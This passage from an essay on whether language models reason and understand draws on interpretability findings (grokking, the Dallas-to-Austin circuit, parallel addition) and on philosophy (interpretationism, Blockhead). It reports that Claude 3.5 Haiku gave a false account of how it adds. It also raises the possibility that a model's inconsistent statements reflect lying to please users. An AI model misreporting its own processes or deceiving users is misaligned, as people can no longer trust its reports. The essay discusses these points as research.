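The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn of the circle does that automatically.

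With a single circle, wrong answers close to the right one score almost as well. The network therefore uses five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. The last column of the table weights the five equally, which only approximates what the network does.

| Candidate for 55 + 71 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total for the network's five circles |
|---|---|---|---|
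| 13 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.994 | −1.97 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.46 |

If this account is right, the network needs only those five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of them from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Finally, they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy stayed the same.

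### From memorised sums to a rule

The network soon got all the training sums right by memorising them, but it failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call such a late jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the network's final method used, so they could measure how well the network did at each stage of training with only those frequencies, and without them. They found that the change was much more gradual than it looked from the network's outputs.

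| Phase | Passes through the data | Inside the network | Performance on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | It stores the training sums and doesn't use the five frequencies | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It gradually comes to rely on the five frequencies | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | It loses the memorised sums | Rises to nearly perfect |

The networks switched from memorised sums to the general method because of *weight decay*, a penalty for large weights. The general method needs smaller weights than memorising the sums does, so the penalty favoured it once both worked. Networks trained without this penalty or something similar never switched.

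After 9,000 passes, the network had already learned the general method, but leftover memorised sums were interfering. A tester who tried new sums at that point would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples. Researchers could show that the network had a competence its performance didn't yet reveal, without having to explain away its failures.

Networks can perform the same task well using different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. Finding a circuit in one network is therefore weak evidence that another network has the same circuit, even if its answers are equally good.

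### Rules that apply to any content

Modular addition involves only one operation on a fixed set of numbers, but according to Nicholas Shea, reasoning requires a procedure that works on any subject matter. Two other studies looked for circuits that implement such a procedure.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs in which each variable stands for a number or for another variable. Here is a simple example:

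- a = 3
- b = 8
- c = a
- d = b
- e = c

To find the value of e, the network has to follow the chain from e to c to a to 3. The programs in the study had chains of up to four steps, along with irrelevant chains like the one from d to b. The network went through three stages in training. At first it output numbers at random. Then it favoured assignments near the start of the program, a shortcut that gives the right answer for e in this example but the wrong one for d. Finally, it developed a systematic mechanism that follows the chain from layer to layer.

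That final mechanism comes close to the working definition of reasoning, because each step depends on the one before and the procedure works for any assignment of values. The study also counts against the claim that a network can't handle variables without a built-in addressable memory, since the transformer architecture has none. But the network was trained only on this task, and a model trained on ordinary text might never learn such a mechanism.

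Syllogisms can be used to test language models. A model should complete "All A are B. All B are C. So all A are" with "C". *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) found a three-stage mechanism for this. The model first tends to repeat the first premise, which would give "B". It then suppresses B, the term that appears in both premises. Other attention heads carry the remaining term, C, to the end of the sentence. The mechanism was also necessary when everyday content replaced the letters.

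However, Beckmann and Queloz describe how other mechanisms that respond to content can override this circuit. A model is more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one in which all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions. This interference helps to interpret the content effects in earlier experiments. These findings are evidence that some models have both a general procedure and associations that interfere with it, as Shea proposes for people.

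It is less clear whether the general procedure amounts to logic. A mechanism that only suppressed the repeated term and wrote the other one would ignore content, but it would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. So all A are" with "C", which is an invalid inference. Testing the circuit on invalid forms as well as valid ones would help to distinguish such a mechanism from one that follows a rule of logic.

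### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Commercial models are far larger than these networks, and nobody can work through all their weights by hand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have done so because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often appear together, or because it first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

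A *feature* here is a pattern in the model's activations that stands for something recognisable. The researchers found features for Texas and for naming a capital, and both contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that change, since the prompt still contained "Dallas". The model must have used the state as an intermediate step, and the step that looks up a capital must work for more than one state.

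In the tracing method described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers replace parts of the network with more interpretable components trained to give approximately the same results. They then draw a graph of how features in this *replacement model* influence one another. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement might reach the same answer in a different way. The swap is much stronger evidence because the researchers made it in the original model. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes another such check, in which researchers replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym". Given "the opposite of small is", the model then wrote "little".

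Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they naturally chose successful cases to present. These cases show that the model sometimes takes intermediate steps internally, but not how often it does so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that developers don't know how their models do most of what they do.

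### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by running several computations in parallel, which isn't how children learn to add at school. One computation estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out that the last digit is 5, and a third finds that the sum ends in 95. The estimate is off by 3, but the answer is still correct because any estimate from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5.

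When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method works, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. Training text contains many explanations of carrying and none of the model's own method, so the model would probably have given the same explanation whichever method it had used. Its explanation therefore fails the grounding condition for introspection.

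The false description counts against the model's account of itself, not against its ability to add.

### Intermediate steps in larger models

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported similar experiments on Anthropic's larger and newer models. The title refers to a theory of consciousness, but the evidence about intermediate steps doesn't depend on that theory.

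For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in the activations that, averaged over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. These directions let them read words that the model hasn't written but is in some sense prepared to write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

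They repeated the swap with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap made the model's top answer fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So the effect seen in the Dallas example also occurs with other prompts and models. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have computed the answer another way or the direction may have captured the concept badly.

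The direction for "spider" might also contain a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would bypass the second step. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared where in the network the two kinds of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use the concept before computing the answer.

The sequence is clearer in a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Opus 4.5 computed without writing any steps. The value 21 was the first to become the most active word, about 71% of the way through the layers. The next value, 42, followed about 8% later, and 49 became the most active only in the final layers. Experiments that copied activations between runs confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation. This is good evidence that the model performed dependent steps within a single pass, which is possible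 according to the theory of transformers, though the theory can't establish that any particular model does it.

To test whether one intermediate state can serve many purposes, the researchers replaced the state for "France" with the one for "China" while the models answered questions about a country's capital, language and continent. They made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. The answer changed as it should in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked best, and those between numbers worked poorly. The models therefore reuse some states quite flexibly, but the France example doesn't show that they do so for every subject.

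These experiments also bear on the earlier problem of probes that read directions the network doesn't use. The researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept and split its direction into the part made up of these word directions and the rest. The word part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented it from acting through the word directions. Most of what such a probe reads may therefore contribute little to the answer.

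When the researchers suppressed the most active word directions across many layers, Sonnet 4.5's score on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model still classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before. Suppression hurt its performance on school maths problems much less when it wrote its reasoning down, which fits the earlier evidence that written steps can carry intermediate results.

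The method is limited to concepts that the model can write as a single token, and the researchers confirmed that the intermediate concept was visible before they tried to swap it. The results would therefore exclude questions where the model reasons with states that don't correspond to a word.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that findings like these are evidence of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, which is close to the second account described earlier. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects.

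| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | One feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Dallas with Texas, and Texas with Austin |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | The modular-addition circuit |

The bridge feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the model received text that named or described the bridge, in any of several languages, or a picture of it. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's output described the model as the bridge. The Texas features plausibly belong to the same tier, but the Dallas prompt alone doesn't show that they respond to other descriptions of Texas.

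The second tier includes fixed facts, such as where Dallas is, and records that change as a situation develops, such as Othello-GPT's record of the board. In the third tier, the model replaces a collection of facts with a procedure that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz don't count an induction head as principled understanding because it completes patterns without connecting any facts. The variable-tracking network doesn't seem to qualify either. It follows a general procedure, which is evidence of reasoning, but its programs are arbitrary and there is nothing in them to understand beyond the assignments.

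Beckmann and Queloz's case for the first two tiers is fairly strong on the connections account, at least for particular concepts and facts. Their case for the third is more doubtful. A pocket calculator also has a compact procedure that covers every sum, and few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network learned its rule by compressing examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's, but it is disputed whether such a difference in history matters to understanding.

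Another test, based on the connections account, could be to change a fact and check whether the right judgements change with it. For example, someone who understands modular addition can switch from a modulus of 113 to one of 12. This network's input consists of two numbers and an equals sign, so it can't be given a different modulus. It has a general rule for one task, but the working definition of understanding requires correct use across varied tasks.

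Beckmann and Queloz also accept that, because the circuit is fixed once training ends, it is evidence only of *crystallized* understanding, the understanding a system already has when it starts a task. Working out the principle behind a new kind of problem would take *fluid* understanding, which tests like ARC-AGI are meant to measure.

### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Some are general, others are shallow or consist of memorised text, and they all seem to work without much central control. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more probable, while the name separately makes basketball more probable and other sports less probable.

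Research by Merullo and colleagues (2025) supports this. They separated weights that matter across many kinds of input from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind made models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but the models largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage in the prompt.

A mixture of mechanisms doesn't by itself show that a model lacks understanding, even if no single grasp of the subject lies behind its answers. The modular-addition network combines five separate calculations, and it is Beckmann and Queloz's best example of principled understanding. The two-digit addition is similar, since each path supplies correct or nearly correct information about the sum and together they determine the answer. If combining several mechanisms doesn't rule out understanding in modular addition,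 it can't be what rules it out in two-digit addition. At most, it shows that the model adds differently from a person following the school method, and people who add in their heads also estimate the total and check the last digit.

In the syllogism circuit, by contrast, the mechanisms favor different answers, and the worse mechanism can determine the output. A model that has a procedure for valid arguments but doesn't use it when the premises sound silly fails to apply the concept of validity correctly across varied uses, which counts against its understanding of that concept. People make the same kind of mistake, and we usually say that their understanding is imperfect rather than absent. That description seems fair for the model too, as long as the general procedure determines its answers in a good share of cases.

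Beckmann and Queloz think that people have an advantage here, because they can notice when a rule of thumb misleads them and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. They regard this drive for simplicity as a mark of mature understanding, and conclude that a language model that performs well doesn't warrant as much trust as a person who performs equally well. Their conclusion about trust is convincing, since a tester usually can't tell which mechanism produced a correct answer or whether it will also produce the next one. But it doesn't follow that the model fails to understand the cases where a general mechanism produces the answer, since many people understand how to add without ever looking for the principle behind carrying.

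## Whether behaviour alone can be enough

Testers usually can't tell which mechanism produced an answer, but philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Some think a system with the right behaviour has beliefs and reasons, whatever is going on inside it, while others think even perfect behaviour isn't enough.

### Interpretationism

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them best explains its behaviour, provided the behaviour is complex enough. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are prominent defenders. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a system desires the goals that its actions promote, and believes whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. If a woman leaves home with an umbrella, we suppose that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. Neither attribution explains much without the other, so interpretationists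 attribute beliefs and desires together, based on a whole pattern of behaviour.

In the opening chess example, a model wrongly announced a fork. An interpretationist would ask whether the model's moves, plans and answers to further questions make most sense if it believes that the knight attacks the rook. On this view, it wouldn't matter whether a probe could find a matching internal state.

Interpretationists hold that having a belief consists in showing the right pattern of behaviour, so the behaviour is more than evidence of the belief. Once a system shows that pattern, they think there is no further fact to discover about whether it has the belief.

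### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever also start from behaviour, but they treat it as evidence and take no position on what beliefs consist of. They begin with the observation that ChatGPT understands the question "What is the capital of France?" and answers it correctly. They then add a network of links between mental states:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
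- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs about it.
- Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Anyone who accepts the first observation and all the links has to accept that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours.

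They defend the observation by arguing that people are excellent at detecting minds. They would put our reliability at well over 99%, since we almost never take a person for a mindless object or think that a refrigerator has beliefs. But these are easy cases, and someone who can always tell a banknote from a bus ticket may still be fooled by a good forgery. They answer that we don't go by outward form, since we readily attribute mental states to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. That is evidence of how we attribute minds, but not evidence that we do so correctly when the behaviour comes from a system trained on human writing.

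The links can also be challenged. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They reply that we normally find out what people know from their answers, as in an exam, and that treating Claude differently without a reason is special pleading. They add that if Claude didn't know the answers, its run of correct ones would look like a fluke.

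Adam can give a reason, however. We learned these links from people, in whom the abilities usually occur together, but researchers have found language models that have some of the abilities without the others. For example, models in the potemkin study defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them. If each of five links held independently 80% of the time, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The correct answers don't have to be a fluke either, because a model could reliably store capital cities without having any intentions. Cappelen and Dever accept that the links can fail, so this doesn't refute them, but it means that researchers should test each link separately.

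Someone who is sure that language models have no intentions can also follow the links backwards and conclude that they don't really answer questions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends the claim in its title and rejects the suggestion that deferring to other speakers could take the place of intentions. So the links can't settle the dispute without some independent reason to trust the starting observation.

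### Blockhead

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that behaviour alone can't be enough. He criticises the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His counterexample is a look-up machine, now called Blockhead.

Imagine that programmers store in a machine every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always makes sense. To give that side a consistent personality, they write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha might give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way.

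The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. On this view, an intelligent system need not work as we do. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but had a very different psychology. His argument rules out at least one way of producing the behaviour but leaves many others open.

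*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The machine doesn't know about recent events, because its programmers wrote every reply in advance. Block points out that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know about them either, so this ignorance doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence.

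### What if nobody could build it?

With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, there are $K^L$ possible sequences of $L$ tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of just 20 tokens. For a conversation of 100 tokens, perhaps 75 words, the number is

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

Most sequences of 100 tokens are gibberish, and Blockhead needs only one reply to each remark, so its programmers could store far fewer than all of them. But it must have a reply to anything the other person types. If that person types half of the 100 tokens, there are still about $10^{235}$ possible inputs, while the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. So nobody could build Blockhead, even though we can describe it.

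Blockhead's physical impossibility matters little if the question is what intelligence is. A definition should give the right result for imaginary cases too, and it would be odd if the meaning of "intelligent" depended on the number of atoms in the universe. An interpretationist can accept that Blockhead has beliefs, though most people find that hard to believe. The interpretationist could instead say that the programmers' beliefs explain Blockhead's replies better than its own would, but then the verdict depends on how the machine works, not only on its behaviour.

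Whether such a machine could exist matters much more if behaviour is only evidence. Cappelen and Dever compare the case to finding a man with a knife standing over a corpse. He could be innocent, but that bare possibility doesn't make us any less confident that he is the murderer. A machine that can't exist is an even weaker reason for doubt. Its impossibility also helps their case, because any real system that converses well on many subjects must work out its replies by some more compact method. Yetman illustrates the limits of stored answers with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give the answer to 13 × 12.

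A compact method may still be a poor one. The realistic alternative to intelligence is a mixture of memorised passages and shallow rules, which a language model has plenty of room to store. Behavioural tests can rule out some such mixtures. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network only on games that began with three of them. The network did equally well on games that began with the fourth. Memorising its training games couldn't explain that result, but a large set of local rules could.

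### The case for looking inside

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives an example of how behaviour can fail to show which mechanism produced it. Suppose a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs have floppy ones, but they also fit the rule that cats have slitted pupils and dogs have round ones. A picture of a dog with pointy ears would distinguish between these two rules, but other rules may also fit its answers to every picture so far.

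Budding therefore distinguishes conforming to a rule from having *tacit knowledge* of it, an idea from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, but it has tacit knowledge of the rule only if an internal structure corresponding to the rule helps cause those outputs.

Budding cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed a language model's record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. Afterwards the model wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. So the same record seems to have affected several answers, which wouldn't happen if the model stored each answer separately. Budding thinks there is convincing but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

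The first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the critical question as whether a model's operations can implement the same processes or algorithms as the mind, at a suitable level of abstraction. This standard requires a closer match with people. It would be good for deciding whether a model thinks as people do, but it might exclude Block's Martians if used to test whether something thinks at all.

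### Why mechanisms need behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that an internal state could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for a belief and still be an *acceptance*, which is a willingness to act on a claim without necessarily believing it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Her acceptance guides what she says and fits with her other claims in court, just as a belief would.

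To find out whether a lawyer believes her client, we could see whether she would trust the client outside the courtroom. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptances vary with the stakes. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false isn't designed to detect that difference. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend combining tools for studying mechanisms with demanding behavioural tests in many contexts.

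They are right that activations alone can't identify a state as a belief, because a state counts as a belief partly because of what it leads the system to do. Interventions also depend on behavioural evidence. Meng and colleagues' edit is evidence about the model's knowledge only because of how the answers changed. But internal evidence is still needed. Researchers could vary the stakes and read the internal state each time, which might show whether the state had changed or only what the model wrote.

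### Strong representations, uncertain goals

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations, because there is good evidence that models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed, such as carrying information and affecting behaviour. But they think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether models have these.

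They don't think it matters that a chatbot acts only by writing, since a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. They find better evidence of goals in coding agents, which divide a task into parts, write a plan, test their code and revise the plan when it fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes something about the code and wants to meet the user's request.

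However, they note that the user sets the agent's goal and that current agents start each session without any memory of the last. The first point seems weak, because employees also get many of their goals from other people. The second counts more against beliefs that persist across sessions than against beliefs that last for one session.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so a model playing chess wants to win and doesn't care about the poetry it wrote in an earlier conversation. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different outputs. In that case, inconsistent statements may be a sign that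 the model is lying, not that it has no beliefs.

The second reply needs more detail before anyone can test it, because almost any output could be an attempt to please someone. A more detailed version could predict that a model's answers will move towards an opinion the user has expressed, but won't change when the question is reworded without revealing anything about what the user wants.

### Two anthropocentric errors

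In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against two ways of using people as the standard. One is to assume that whenever a model fails a test, it lacks the competence the test measures. *Deflating Deflationism* describes a human error that illustrates the problem. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often confidently remember that "sleep" was on it when it wasn't. Psychologists usually explain this by association between the words, and don't conclude that people can't remember lists.

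The other error is to assume that a model lacks a competence because it succeeds in a different way from people. For example, it would be wrong to deny that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add just because it doesn't use the method taught in school.

But some unfamiliar methods, such as Blockhead's, are a sign that a competence is missing. A critic should therefore identify a fault in the method other than its being unlike ours. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's digit-sorting rule in ConceptARC depended on an arbitrary choice of digits, which would be as much a fault in a person's rule.

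### The standard for people and animals

We rarely look inside people's heads before deciding that they understand us. *Deflating Deflationism* argues that, other things being equal, we should apply the same standards to machines as to people and animals. It quotes Stevan Harnad, who says that if a lifelong pen pal had convinced us he had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change our view just because he turned out to be a machine.

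The same standard can require different evidence from a language model than from a person or an animal, because the model's training on human writing offers another explanation of its fluency. Without such a reason, the difference would be arbitrary. If a student has seen an exam paper in advance, we ask them to sit another exam, though we would accept the first result from a student who hadn't seen it. A language model that solves a new puzzle may have read many descriptions of similar puzzles, which a crow can't have done.

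We also start out knowing more about people, because each of us can reason from our own case to others with similar bodies and brains. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts that we have less evidence about a chatbot, although it regards bodies as irrelevant in principle.

Behaviour can be enough when the tests rule out the other plausible explanations. For example, Pfungst controlled what Clever Hans could see and found out how Hans got his answers, without examining the horse's brain. Evidence about the mechanism is more valuable when tests can't rule out those explanations, as when nobody outside the company knows what a model was trained on.

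### The same data and opposite verdicts

Some disagreements would remain even with complete access. For example, two researchers could accept every measurement of the small modular-addition network from the stage when it had only memorised its training sums, and still disagree about whether it represented the sums.

The first thinks representing something means having internal states that carry information about it and using that information. The network's states carried information about the training sums, and it used them to answer, so she says it represented those sums. The second thinks representation also requires a general model of the domain, which the network didn't yet have, so he says it represented nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise say that memorisation in language models is compatible with representation on the first account but may rule it out on the second.

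Another test or edit wouldn't settle their disagreement, because both researchers expect the same results. They need to agree on what "represent" means, or report the memorised sums and the missing general rule as separate findings. The working definition of representation favours the first researcher because it doesn't require a general rule. If the question were whether the network was reasoning about the sums, the working definition of reasoning would favour the second.
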